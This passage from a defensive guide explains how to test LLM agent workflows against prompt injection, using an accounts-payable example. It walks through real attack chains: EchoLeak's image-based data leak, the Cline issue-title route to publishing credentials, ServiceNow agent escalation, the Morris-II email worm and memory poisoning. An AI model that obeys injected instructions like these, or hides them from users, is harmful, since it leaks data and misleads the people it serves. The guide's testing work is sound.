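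He and colleagues repeated the comparison with another model and another training method. In the other three combinations of model and method, the difference was only one or two tasks, and the PISmith copy did better in one combination. The study is therefore weak evidence that the larger collection made the model less safe, but better evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a safer model.

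They say this happened because both tools kept rewording a few techniques. If a tool misleads an agent by claiming that the user's task is finished, it can keep earning its reward by repeating that claim on other tasks. Both tools encourage variety but measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool met the variety requirement by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

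He and colleagues built a third tool, which earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new technique. It produced the largest collection, 8,299 attacks, and the copy trained on them failed only 8 of the 40 tasks, so size alone was not the problem. But the three tools also differed in how they sampled attacks, and nobody has compared the grades that a model gave the techniques with human judgement. He and colleagues do not claim that lack of variety is the only cause of the gap.

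Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* concludes that the number of distinct techniques in a test is more useful to a company buying an AI agent than the number of successful attacks. However, no standard list of techniques exists. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that earlier projects encourage or count variety in different ways, and that none provides a fixed set of categories for comparing them. A vendor that claims to have tested 40 techniques should therefore list them.

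The accounts-payable team can group its successful attacks by hand. For each one, a tester writes a sentence explaining how the text redirected the model, leaving out supplier names, amounts and account numbers. Attacks with the same explanation go in the same group, and an attack that combines two techniques goes in both. The team then reports a success rate for each group, because otherwise a tool that keeps repeating one technique would determine the overall rate.

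### A results table for one path

The results below are invented and are for the path that starts with near-invisible text in an invoice. The testers wrote 200 different invoices, 50 for each of four techniques, and ran each one once. They also ran 50 invoices with no hidden text. Every run stopped before the clerk's approval because the clerks need a separate test.

| Technique in the hidden text | Test number in the ticket | Test number in model B's draft | 95% interval for the draft |
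|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the summary is already finished | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0% to 6% |
| Imitates a company policy | 1 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 0.4% to 10% |
| Poses as a field in the ticket system | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 0.4% to 10% |
| Supplies a "missing" account number | 17 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 19% to 44% |
| **All four techniques** | **20 of 200** | **17 of 200** | **5% to 13%** |
| No hidden text (control) | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0% to 6% |

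The rows with no successes use the rule of three, and the others use the Wilson interval. Beside the table, the team records the date, the configuration it tested, how it checked for the test number, and how many invoices lost their hidden text in the PDF program.

The test number appears only in the hidden text, so even one match shows that the text reached the draft. The control runs guard against testers forgetting to clear the supplier database, which could make the number reappear from an earlier run.

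The overall rate of 8.5% depends on the testers' decision to give each technique 50 invoices. An attacker would use whichever technique worked best. If an attacker sent five invoices, the chance of getting at least one false number into a draft would be 36% at the overall rate, but 83% at the 30% rate for the "missing" account number. Even at the low end of that technique's interval, the chance would be about 65%. The team should record this path as a finding at the 30% rate, and then test how often the clerks reject such drafts.

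## Testing generated text that software runs or displays

Some generated text, such as web code that model A copies from an invoice into the ticket, can do harm as soon as a program processes it, before anyone approves anything. A false account number in a payment draft, by contrast, does no harm until a clerk approves it.

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers software that passes a model's output to other components without enough checking or cleaning. Overreliance is a separate problem, in which people or programs depend too heavily on the output being correct. Improper output handling was fifth in the 2025 list and comes last in SC Media's summary of the ten categories for 2026.

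### How a model changes an injection flaw

Injection flaws are much older than language models, and many still don't involve a model. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises a recent case reported by The Register. Someone posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments to 61 public projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. Each post hid a shell command (an instruction to the operating system) that would run only if the project's automation pasted the post directly into shell code. The security company Radware found evidence that this happened in two cases.

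In a conventional injection attack, the attacker writes the exact string that the program runs. When a model generates that string, the attacker writes only to the model's input. A filter on incoming invoices, for example, may not find the dangerous string, because an invoice can describe in plain words what the model then writes as code. The string may also change from one run to the next. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attacker no longer needs to control the program's syntax, only to influence what the model produces.

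OWASP therefore advises developers to treat the model like any other user and validate what it sends. In the accounts payable workflow, the ticket system should handle model A's summary as if the supplier had typed it.

The older defences still work when the model supplies only a value. A parameterised query can safely search for any supplier name that model B writes. But if model B writes the whole query, there is no separate value to protect. OWASP describes a user who asks a chat feature for a query that deletes every table in a database. That query is valid, so encoding its characters wouldn't help. The developer has to restrict what the database account can do, or let the model choose only from a fixed set of queries.

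### Seven sinks and their checks

| Sink | What the program does with the text | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The browser treats tags as part of the page and may run scripts in them. | Encode the text so that the browser displays tags as ordinary characters. |
| Link or image | The browser requests an image's address immediately and a link's address after a click. Either address can contain stolen data. | Remove outside images. Allow links only to approved sites. |
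| Database query | The database carries out the command. | Use fixed queries with slots for values, and an account with few permissions. |
| Shell command | The shell runs the line, including any extra commands in it. | Call one specific program and pass the model's text as a separate value. |
| Spreadsheet cell | The spreadsheet may calculate text that starts with an equals sign or certain other characters. Some formulas can contact outside addresses. | Store text as text and amounts as numbers. |
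| Configuration file | Another program reads the file later and applies its settings. | Keep the model's account from writing there, or accept only listed settings and values. |
| Build script | The build system runs it, sometimes with credentials for publishing software. | Review the script first, and run it without those credentials. |

The check depends on the sink because each sink needs the text treated differently. Encoding that makes a supplier's name safe on a web page doesn't make it safe in a database query. A single cleaning step right after model A would therefore not be enough if the ticket also goes into a spreadsheet.

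Spreadsheets matter to accounts departments, which export a lot of data. A CSV file, which stores a table as plain text with commas between the values, can't reliably mark a cell as text. Deleting suspicious first characters would damage real data, since the amount on a credit note may start with a minus sign. An export program that creates a spreadsheet file with a fixed type for each column is safer.

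Developers often restrict shell commands to a list of approved programs. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes this as a limited defence when attackers can influence the model. A command that installs a package or runs a project's tests also executes whatever code the package or tests contain. If the list includes a package installer, an attacker may be able to run almost any code.

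Text that an agent writes to a configuration file may not take effect until later. NVIDIA's red team warns that an agent with no shell can still cause code to run if it can write to a file that another process later executes. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a case, investigated by Forever Security, in which an instruction file in the Downloads folder led OpenAI's coding agent Codex to change its own settings. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so every later session ran the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened. In Forever's tests, Codex ran the command in more than 90% of attempts. Testers who write a marker into a configuration file should therefore start a second session before recording a pass.

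### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that Aim Labs demonstrated in 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public material without reproducing it:

1. The attacker emailed an employee. The message read like an ordinary business request to its recipient, and Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts missed it.
2. The employee later asked Copilot about internal work. Copilot searched the employee's mail and files for relevant text, and put the attacker's email into the same prompt as the company's documents.
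3. Copilot followed the email and wrote an answer containing an image whose address included confidential data. A filter should have removed outside links, but it missed one of the ways to write them in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text.
4. The program that displayed the answer requested the image automatically. A content security policy, which limits the sites a page can load material from, would have blocked the attacker's own site. The attacker instead used a Microsoft Teams service that the policy allowed. That service fetched whatever address it received, which delivered the data to the attacker.

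The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would at most have seen a broken image.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content, but they don't establish exactly what the May fix changed. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

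Reddy and Gujral also list which defences would stop each step. They describe some entries as test results, but say elsewhere that they ran no experiments, so the list is best read as a set of predictions. They predict that a list of approved addresses would block the route through Teams, but the attack worked because Teams was already on such a list. Testers should check whether any approved site will fetch an address that a stranger supplies.

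In a related attack called ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent leak data by visiting the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers rather than the victim's browser. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the victim's browser and the company's monitoring might show no trace of the agent's request. To catch this kind of leak, testers need to watch the server that would receive the data.

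### The Cline build pipeline

A build pipeline is a series of automated steps that tests, packages and publishes software. The company behind Cline, an open-source coding assistant, added Claude, an AI model, to its pipeline on 21 December 2025. According to Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company's own account, Claude sorted new issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can post. The pipeline copied each issue's title into Claude's instructions and gave Claude access to a shell.

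The security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) how an attacker could get from that title to a published release. The title would present installing a package as necessary before sorting the issue. Claude would write an ordinary install command, and the shell would run it. The package's install script would then run before Claude could inspect it.

The sorting job had no permission to change Cline's code or publish a release, but it shared a cache of reusable files with the job that published a new version each night. The attacker's program could fill the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, which would make GitHub delete the older files. It could then save altered files under the names that the nightly job used. The nightly job would load them and run the attacker's code with access to Cline's publishing credentials.

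Khan tested the first step on a copy of the project. Claude Opus 4.5 ran the install command in every attempt, although it had the lowest failure rate in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but the request may have looked legitimate because installing packages is routine in a software project.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February, after several of his messages went unanswered. Cline removed the automation within 30 minutes. But when its staff replaced the publishing credentials, they deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used it to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool that installed an unrelated, legitimate program. It remained available for about eight hours. Khan had already seen signs that someone had tampered with the cache, but couldn't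 confirm that they had got in through an issue title. His test showed that the model would run the command, and the unauthorised release showed that someone had the credential, but the connection between the two is likely rather than proven.

In response, Cline stopped using the model to sort issues and removed the cache from its publishing jobs. Either change alone would have broken this attack chain. Rizwan concludes that giving shell access to a model that reads outsiders' text amounts to giving it to every GitHub user.

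Cline's model ran commands itself, but in other designs the model only writes an answer and a later script acts on it. OpenAI's Codex project, for example, used a model to choose labels for new issues and a script to apply them. Wang and colleagues searched 13,392 automated GitHub processes that used AI tools and judged 496 exploitable. In 419 of the 496, a later script used the model's output. In 103, outside text reached an agent that could act directly, and 26 had both problems. Four existing scanners, two of them adapted for the comparison, each found at most 78 of the 496. They found none of the paths through model output because they stopped following the text once it reached the model.

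Wang and colleagues confirmed these cases by manual review, without attacking the live projects. One widely used tool accounted for 393 of the 496, so the total partly reflects a single popular design. The researchers recommend restricting outputs to expected values, such as a fixed set of labels. An attacker could still make the model choose the wrong label, but couldn't add a command to it.

Actual attacks on such agents seem less common than these weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that recorded incidents are relatively few. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined GitHub text that is hidden on the formatted page but usually reaches agents. HeadTopics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査* ("Hidden text on GitHub that people can't see") summarises the results. Of 2,281 hidden messages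 addressed to AI in issues, pull requests and comments, only 43 were attacks on other people's agents. When the researchers tried those 43 on five models, four never followed them, while the fifth, a small, fast model, followed eight. A company that uses a small model to save money on routine sorting should therefore test that model, because a larger one may resist attacks that the small one follows.

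### Testing the sink before the entry point

The testers start with the sinks in the threat model and add any that receive copies of the output, such as notification emails, search previews, exports and log viewers. They then test each sink in two stages.

In the first stage, the testers put a harmless marker string where the model's output would normally appear. The simplest way is to temporarily replace the model with a small program that always returns the same text, leaving everything after the model in place, including the filters. For a web page, the marker might contain a tag that makes a word bold. If the word appears in bold, the page interprets tags in model output, and the testers should check whether it also runs scripts. They need a separate marker for every notation the sink understands. A test that used only the most common kind of Markdown link would have missed the gap in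 Copilot's filter.

The first stage should run on the real software or an exact copy. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports 69 attacks on live GitHub pipelines, of which 14 succeeded. AgentDojo, the simulated benchmark that Nasr and colleagues used, wrongly predicted that 10 of those 14 would fail. Two other simulators missed all 14 but still matched the live results more often overall (80% against AgentDojo's 74%), because most of the attacks failed. Some attacks worked because GitHub had stored an access token in a settings file that the simulators didn't include. Isbarov and colleagues point out that none of the three simulators was designed for build pipelines.

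In the second stage, the testers restore the model and try to produce the same marker through the entry point. They might send invoices that ask for it openly, hide the request, or include text the model is likely to quote. Unlike the first stage, this one needs many attempts.

The two results together show what to repair:

| | The marker reaches the sink through the entry point | The marker doesn't reach the sink |
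|---|---|---|
| **The sink interprets the marker** | An outsider can trigger the flaw. Repair the sink first, then examine how the text got through. | The sink is faulty, and only the earlier steps stand in the way. Repair the sink. |
| **The sink treats the marker as plain text** | The sink works. Check the other places that receive the same output. | The tests found no flaw. Keep both for later versions. |

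If a single test from invoice to browser found nothing, the testers wouldn't know whether the page was safe or the model had left out the marker. Suppose a page loads external images, but an injected invoice gets one into the ticket only 1% of the time. Fifty complete tests would have a 60% chance of missing the flaw, while the first stage would normally find it in one run. The testers can also record that the first stage's result doesn't depend on the model.

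### The ticket and the payment draft

For accounts payable, ordinary business names make good markers. The apostrophe in "O'Brien" can break a badly written database query, and the ampersand in "Smith & Sons" can break an XML payment file because ampersands have a special meaning in XML.

| Output | Sink | First-stage marker | Sign of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Ticket page | A word inside a bold tag | The word appears in bold. |
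| Ticket | Notification email | An image on the testers' server | The server receives a request when a tester opens the email. |
| Ticket | Weekly spreadsheet | A supplier name written as a simple sum | The cell shows the answer to the sum. |
| Payment draft | Approval screen | An image in the explanation | The testers' server receives a request. |
| Payment draft | Supplier database | The name "O'Brien" | The query fails or changes the name. |
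| Payment draft | Payment file | The name "Smith & Sons" | The test payment system rejects the file or reads the name incorrectly. |

The ticket also goes to model B, which needs different tests because a model doesn't interpret text by fixed rules.

Suppose the approval screen requests the testers' image in the first stage. In the second stage, the testers send 100 invoices designed to make model B add such an image, and none succeeds. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. The developer should switch off outside images on the approval screen, which would not hinder the clerks, and rerun the first stage to confirm that the fix works.

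The spreadsheet might give the opposite result. If an invoice shows the supplier's name as a sum, model A may copy it into the ticket every time, because its job is to copy names accurately. Changing model A's instructions would make it worse at that job and might not fix the flaw. The export program should instead store the name as text.

Neither stage catches a harmful value that is correctly formatted. Account numbers in many countries include check digits that catch typing errors, but the number of a fraudster's real account passes that check. For an ordinary payment, a program can compare the account number in the draft with the one in the supplier record and block any mismatch. If the draft would change the record itself, the old account number can't confirm the new one, so someone has to call the supplier on a phone number that was on file before the request arrived.

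## Testing generated text that other models read

When one model reads a ticket that another model wrote, the encoding that protects a web page doesn't protect the reading model. A request hidden in an invoice may still work as an instruction two steps later.

### How an instruction gets through a summary

Model A can pass on an outsider's text because it obeyed the text or because it did its job well. In the first case, the invoice contains an instruction to put a certain sentence in the ticket, and model A follows it. A self-replicating prompt is an instruction for each model to copy the whole prompt into its output, so that the next model receives it too. In the second case, the invoice contains a note about how to handle the payment, and model A mentions the note because an accurate summary should include it. Model B still receives the outsider's instruction, even though model A followed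 only the company's instructions.

Models often reword injected text as they pass it on. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents' memory, distinguishes exact copies of the injected text from rewritten versions that keep its meaning and fragments that keep part of it. A rewritten version can be more dangerous than a copy because it may leave out where a claim came from. For example, model A might write "Payments to this supplier go to a new account" instead of "The invoice asks for payments to go to a new account". Model B then can't tell from the text that the claim came from an invoice.

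### Why the second model may trust the text more

Model B receives a ticket from the company's own system, in the same format as every other ticket, and usually can't distinguish a stranger's words from the rest. Stored memories have the same problem. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a 2026 study of memory poisoning, notes that agents retrieve long-term memories without verifying their origin. Its attacks on two agents succeeded about half the time on average, and existing defences against prompt injection only partly covered these attacks.

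There is some evidence that models are less careful with each other. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested ran a malicious program when another agent prompted it to. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents disclosed more unnecessary information as the researchers raised the trust between them. Both studies used models that are now old.

Newer results are mixed. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna with a memory system called A-MEM. The injected text worked 25% of the time when the agent first read it and 23% of the time when the agent retrieved it from memory, so storing it in memory did not make it more effective. They then used an automated search to tailor the text to later sessions. With another system, Letta, the tailored text worked 26% of the time at first reading and 64% of the time when retrieved. The comparison is uneven because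 the search rewarded later success, but it shows what an attacker could aim for. The accounts-payable team can measure the effect directly by giving model B the same sentence twice, once labelled as the supplier's words and once as part of an ordinary ticket.

### Direct handoffs between agents

In a direct handoff, one agent's output goes straight into the next agent's prompt. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) gave an early demonstration of attacks on such handoffs, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They built chains in which the first agent read an email, PDF or web page and later agents planned, summarised, edited and wrote. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, attacks that didn't copy themselves often failed to get past the second agent. Self-replicating prompts got further, but the chain broke if any agent failed to pass the prompt on. Self-replicating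 prompts succeeded about 20% more often when all the agents shared the full message history, since later agents could then read the prompt directly.

GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted these attacks better than the stronger GPT-4o, partly because it more often copied only part of the prompt or did nothing. Zhu and Yang's warning about weak agents that only look safe applies here too.

Lee and Tiwari also tried labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. On its own, this reduced the attack success rate by only 5%. Combining the labels with a special symbol that marked agents' text stopped every attack, but the attacks were handwritten. Lee and Tiwari warn that automated ones might get through. Model B also can't learn from a label such as "written by model A" that the account number came from a supplier.

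*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) tested handoffs in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets agents shop on a user's behalf. The user approves a series of digitally signed documents, called mandates, so that nobody can alter the purchase afterwards. The researchers built a test system with four agents, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash. They hid an instruction in a product description, which the merchant's agent passed to the user's shopping agent.

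In ten requests for outdoor basketball shoes, the shopping agent ranked the attacker's product first every time, and in six the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. Ten runs without the instruction produced no such result. The signatures remained valid throughout because they protect a purchase only after the agent has chosen it. A clerk's approval has the same limit, because it proves that the clerk accepted an account number but not that the number is right.

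Debi and colleagues also posed as a user and asked for other customers' data. This direct injection exposed another account in 2 of 10 trials (95% interval about 6% to 51%). The study used one model and one shopping request, and a product ranked first may still not be bought. The study is good evidence that signatures don't prevent the attack, but weak evidence of how often the attack would work elsewhere.

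### Shared records

An attacker can write to a shared record, such as a ticket, and be gone by the time an agent reads it with someone else's permissions.

Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security for business software, demonstrated this in Now Assist, the AI assistant on ServiceNow's workplace platform (The Hacker News, November 2025). He set up an account that could file tickets but couldn't read other people's. He then filed a ticket and, in its description, asked any AI agent reading it to copy a confidential ticket's contents into his ticket, with help from other agents if necessary.

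When an administrator asked an agent to categorise Costello's ticket, the agent called another agent that could edit records. The confidential text then appeared in Costello's ticket, where his account could read it. By default, Now Assist agents use the permissions of whoever starts the task, in this case the administrator. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give an attacker's account the administrator role and to email data out.

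The attack relied on default settings, which automatically put agents deployed in the same place on one team and let them find each other. ServiceNow told Costello that this was intended and clarified its documentation. He recommends splitting agents into small teams by task and having a user supervise any tool that edits records or sends email. Splitting the teams adds no work at run time, but supervision gives someone more to review. AppOmni, which sells a product that monitors for such attacks, gives no success rate. ServiceNow customers can check the settings without that product.

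Files can also serve as shared records. In *CARI* (2026), an attack made a coding agent write the attacker's instruction into a new test file. A fresh agent ran the file, followed the instruction and created another file for the next agent. The instruction survived all five handoffs, even though the agents shared no conversation history. The study claims only that such a chain is possible and doesn't estimate how often each handoff would work.

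### Searchable document stores

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a document store, such as a collection of a company's old emails, for the documents most similar to the current request and adds them to the model's prompt. An outsider's email can therefore reappear in a prompt months later, if it is similar enough to the request.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, used this to build a self-replicating email prompt, which they named Morris-II after a 1988 internet worm. They wrote their own email assistant and gave it the mailboxes of 20 Enron employees, with 100 publicly available emails from each. To each mailbox they added an email containing the prompt, which was designed to work if the assistant retrieved that email while drafting a reply. The model would then copy the prompt into the reply and add private details from other emails. The recipient's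 assistant would store that reply, and the process could start again.

With 20 emails in the prompt, the combined success rate for replies on Gemini 1.5 Flash was about 20%. Cohen and colleagues calculated this by multiplying the average rates for retrieving the email, copying the prompt and leaking data. Retrieval depended heavily on the email's opening. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it found the email 77% of the time if the email began with a paragraph about Enron, but about 20% of the time if the email began with general greetings.

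Another test assumed that every assistant in a chain retrieved the email. The prompt and the stolen data then came through more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh assistant, and 40% to 80% of the time by the twentieth.

The 20% figure is probably too high for an ordinary mailbox. The assistant put 20 emails into the prompt from a mailbox of about 100, so the poisoned email competed with few others for a place in the prompt. The test also took place entirely in a laboratory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the attack needs no click from the recipient but needs software that automatically stores, retrieves and processes the email.

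Cohen and colleagues built a filter that looks for similarity between a model's input and output. It caught every worm in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases. The filter is less suited to model A than to an email assistant, because model A's output should resemble its input. It may also miss an instruction that appears in the output only as a paraphrase.

### Long-term memory

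Long-term memory consists of notes that software saves from one session and supplies in later ones. Unlike with a document store, a model usually decides what to save and may rewrite it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) also distinguishes attacks that return only when a search retrieves them from attacks that return without a search. If the software adds a note to every session, an attack in that note returns even when the note doesn't resemble the user's request.

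In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the stages of such an attack separately. They hid text in documents to make assistants save a false memory about the user. For the later stages, they put the false memories directly into storage, to have enough test cases even for models that rarely saved them. The results below are for memories meant to change an agent's actions.

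| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The model saves the false memory | 91.5% | 6.5% |
| A related request retrieves it | 96% | 94% |
| An unrelated request retrieves it | 13% | 14% |
| The agent acts on it after a related request retrieves it | 79% | 60% |
| The agent acts on it after an unrelated request retrieves it | 13% | 6% |

Sonnet rarely saved the false memory but usually acted on one that was already there. A model that rarely saves false memories therefore offers limited protection if it reads from a store filled by a model that saves them more often. Testers should also ask about the subject of the false memory in the later session, since a question about office supplies may never retrieve a false memory about bank accounts.

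Telling the model not to save memories from documents helped only some models. With one optimised version of this instruction, the rate at which Kimi K2.6 saved false memories about conversations and preferences fell from 95% to 6%. When Pulipaka and colleagues adapted the attack to the defence, the rate rose to 65%.

Yang and colleagues followed each injection through a series of later tasks. With the memory system A-MEM, the agent retrieved the injected text in 90% of later tasks and acted on it in 23% of those cases, so the attack worked in 21% of later tasks. In 46% of the series, at least one later task went wrong. Graphiti, another memory system, stored the text almost every time, but the agent retrieved it in only 33% of later tasks.

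The amount of other material in memory made a large difference. In a harder test that mixed task types, Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations. Retrieval fell in all five systems, and the attack never worked in later tasks with Letta. With Memora, it still worked at least once in 45% of the series. Testing on an empty memory can therefore exaggerate the risk.

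Agents also wrote the injected text into new memories as they worked. Deleting the original entry may leave these copies behind, so a cleanup has to search the whole memory store.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result can look normal. In one case, an imported note names the wrong company as the recipient of an expense payment, and the agent saves this as a rule. After the testers remove the note and start a new session, the agent writes a complete expense summary that names the wrong recipient.

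Saved rules from outside content changed the later decision 59% to 76% of the time across four combinations of agent and model. Quoting the attacker's value without adopting it didn't count. In an average of 56% of cases, the agent adopted the value, completed its task and showed no other sign of trouble. These rates cover only cases in which the agent had saved the rule, and the earlier task had explicitly asked it to adopt a working convention, so they provide little evidence of how often an ordinary invoice would create such a rule.

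### Tracing a marker through the workflow

To find out which of these routes exist in accounts payable, the testers can follow one harmless marker:

1. Put a new marker in each test invoice. It should include a unique string, such as an invented order reference, and a small unwanted request, such as assigning the payment to test cost centre T-418.
2. Search every place the text could reach: model A's input, the ticket, model B's input, the draft, the search index, any stored memory and the logs.
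3. At each place, record whether the marker is exact, reworded, partial or absent, and whether a model only mentioned the request or carried it out.
4. Remove the invoice and its ticket from the test system, start a new session and process another invoice. Repeat this after a day, a week and a realistic amount of other work.
5. Repeat the later sessions under the other clerk's account, and with a different supplier.

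The marker needs both parts because a search for an exact string can miss a paraphrase. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about memory, where the meaning can survive without the original words. A person or a second model should therefore read a sample of the text in which the search found nothing.

The results for one marker might look like this:

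| Place | What the testers find | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | "The supplier asks for cost centre T-418" | Reworded, treated as data |
| Model B's explanation | The request, with a comment that it needs checking | Treated as data |
| Draft's cost-centre field | T-418 | Acted on |
| A draft for the same supplier a week after the cleanup | T-418 | Acted on from a stored copy |
| The other clerk's draft for a different supplier | T-418 | Acted on across users and suppliers |

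The last two rows are much more serious than the third because they mean that one invoice can affect unrelated payments and that deleting the invoice doesn't end the attack.

As in the entry-point tests, a missing marker proves little if no model read the document that contained it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which uses markers to trace agents to their owners, gives the same warning.

The logs should record which session created or changed each stored entry, so that the team can work backwards from a bad draft. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes a tool that works backwards in this way by linking the logs of earlier and later sessions. In an exploratory test, it found the original injection in more than 85% of 45 cases reproduced from an earlier study of stored prompt injection. It works best with agents that record their reasoning before each action, which not every product does.

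### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that in the marker tests, the request survives model A's summary in 30% of runs, model B acts on it in 40% of those, and the clerk misses half of the resulting drafts. The attack then succeeds in 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.06, or 6%, of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who sent ten invoices would have about a 46% chance of at least one success.

Multiplying the rates is correct only if the team measured each one on the cases that got through the previous step. Teams often test the steps separately instead, for example by pasting the original request into a ticket to see whether model B follows it. This test includes requests that the summary would have left out.

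Suppose the testers try two wordings equally often and test each step separately:

| | Survives the summary | Model B acts on it | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite business request | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| Obvious command | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| **Average** | **30%** | **40%** | **18%** |

The averages are the same as before, and multiplying them gives 12%. But the wording that survives the summary is also the one model B follows, so both steps succeed 18% of the time. If the clerk misses half of these drafts, 9% of attempts succeed instead of 6%. If model B followed the obvious command 70% of the time and the polite request only 10%, the averages wouldn't change, but only 3% of attempts would succeed.

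The clerk's decision can also depend on the earlier steps. A draft with a tidy explanation from model B may be harder to catch than the average planted test item. If the clerk misses 80% of such drafts, the 9% rises to 14.4%. Separate averages of 30%, 40% and 50% are compatible with any final figure from 0% to 30%. The team should therefore run some complete attempts from invoice to approval, even if it also tests each step alone.

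The calculation also changes if the request can bypass a step. Suppose the ticket has the original invoice attached and model B opens it. Model B then receives the request every time, whatever model A wrote. If it still acts on 40% of the requests and the clerk misses half of the drafts, 20% of attempts succeed.

### The cheapest step to break

Halving any one of the three rates halves the final rate, so the team should compare the drawbacks of each reduction. A better prompt for model A might cut the survival rate from 30% to 15% and the final rate from 6% to 3%, but an attacker can adapt to the new prompt. The clerk could catch more bad drafts by phoning suppliers, but would have to do this every day, and each call takes ten minutes.

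The handoff between the models is probably the easiest place to intervene. The developer can make model A fill in fixed fields for the supplier number, invoice number, amount and due date, and have a program reject anything else. Model B receives only those fields, with no attachment. Clerks who need model A's free-text notes can still see them on the ticket page. This takes some one-time development work but adds no time per draft.

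The team should then rerun the marker test from the invoice, because model B could still receive the notes through a forgotten route, such as a search of old tickets. Fixed fields also let through false values in the correct format, such as €9,000 instead of €900, so a program should compare the amount with the purchase order.

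## Why human review weakens under load

The clerk's approval is the last check before the payment system acts. It can fail because the clerk runs out of time, or because the clerk stops noticing bad drafts even with enough time.

### How many drafts two clerks can review

The two clerks have 600 minutes a day between them. If a proper review of an ordinary draft takes 1.5 minutes, the usual 300 drafts take 450 minutes, or 75% of that time. The other 150 minutes are enough for 15 ten-minute calls to suppliers who have asked to change their bank details.

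At 400 drafts a day, the reviews fill all 600 minutes and leave no time for calls. At 600 drafts, they would take 900 minutes. The clerks can keep their usual pace and let 200 drafts a day pile up, or spend one minute on each draft and make no calls. Suppliers waiting for payment will press for the second option.

A backlog also outlasts the flood that caused it. Five days at 600 drafts a day leave 1,000 unreviewed. When the volume returns to 300, the clerks have time for only 100 old drafts a day, so the backlog from a one-week flood takes another two weeks to clear, again without any phone calls.

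### Why queues grow before the clerks are fully busy

Delays can start before the volume reaches 400, which would be the limit if drafts arrived at even intervals and each took exactly 1.5 minutes. Twelve drafts may arrive together after a quiet half-hour, and the clerks can't recover the unused time. The busier they are on average, the less spare time they have to absorb the next cluster.

A standard formula from queueing theory shows the effect. For two clerks who share one queue, the average wait before a review begins is:

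r × u² / (1 − u²)

Here r is the average review time and u is the share of time the clerks are busy. The formula assumes that drafts arrive at random and that review times vary widely.

| Drafts a day | Share of time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 75% | 2 minutes |
| 360 | 90% | 6 minutes |
| 380 | 95% | 14 minutes |
| 396 | 99% | 74 minutes |

These are long-run averages, and a queue at 99% would take more than one five-hour day to reach its average. The exact figures matter less than how sharply the wait grows. Going from 300 to 380 drafts adds 27% more work but makes the wait about seven times as long.

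The same formula shows why skimming is tempting. At 380 drafts, cutting each review from 90 seconds to 72 reduces the wait from 14 minutes to less than two. Everyone notices the shorter queue, but a bad draft approved by mistake may go unnoticed for weeks.

### The curl project's security reports

Reviewers can be overloaded even when no one is attacking them. The curl project, which maintains a free program for transferring data, began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports were worthless text from AI tools, and only about one in twenty described a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person team for half an hour to a few hours. At the low end, the team spent about 30 hours of work for each real vulnerability.

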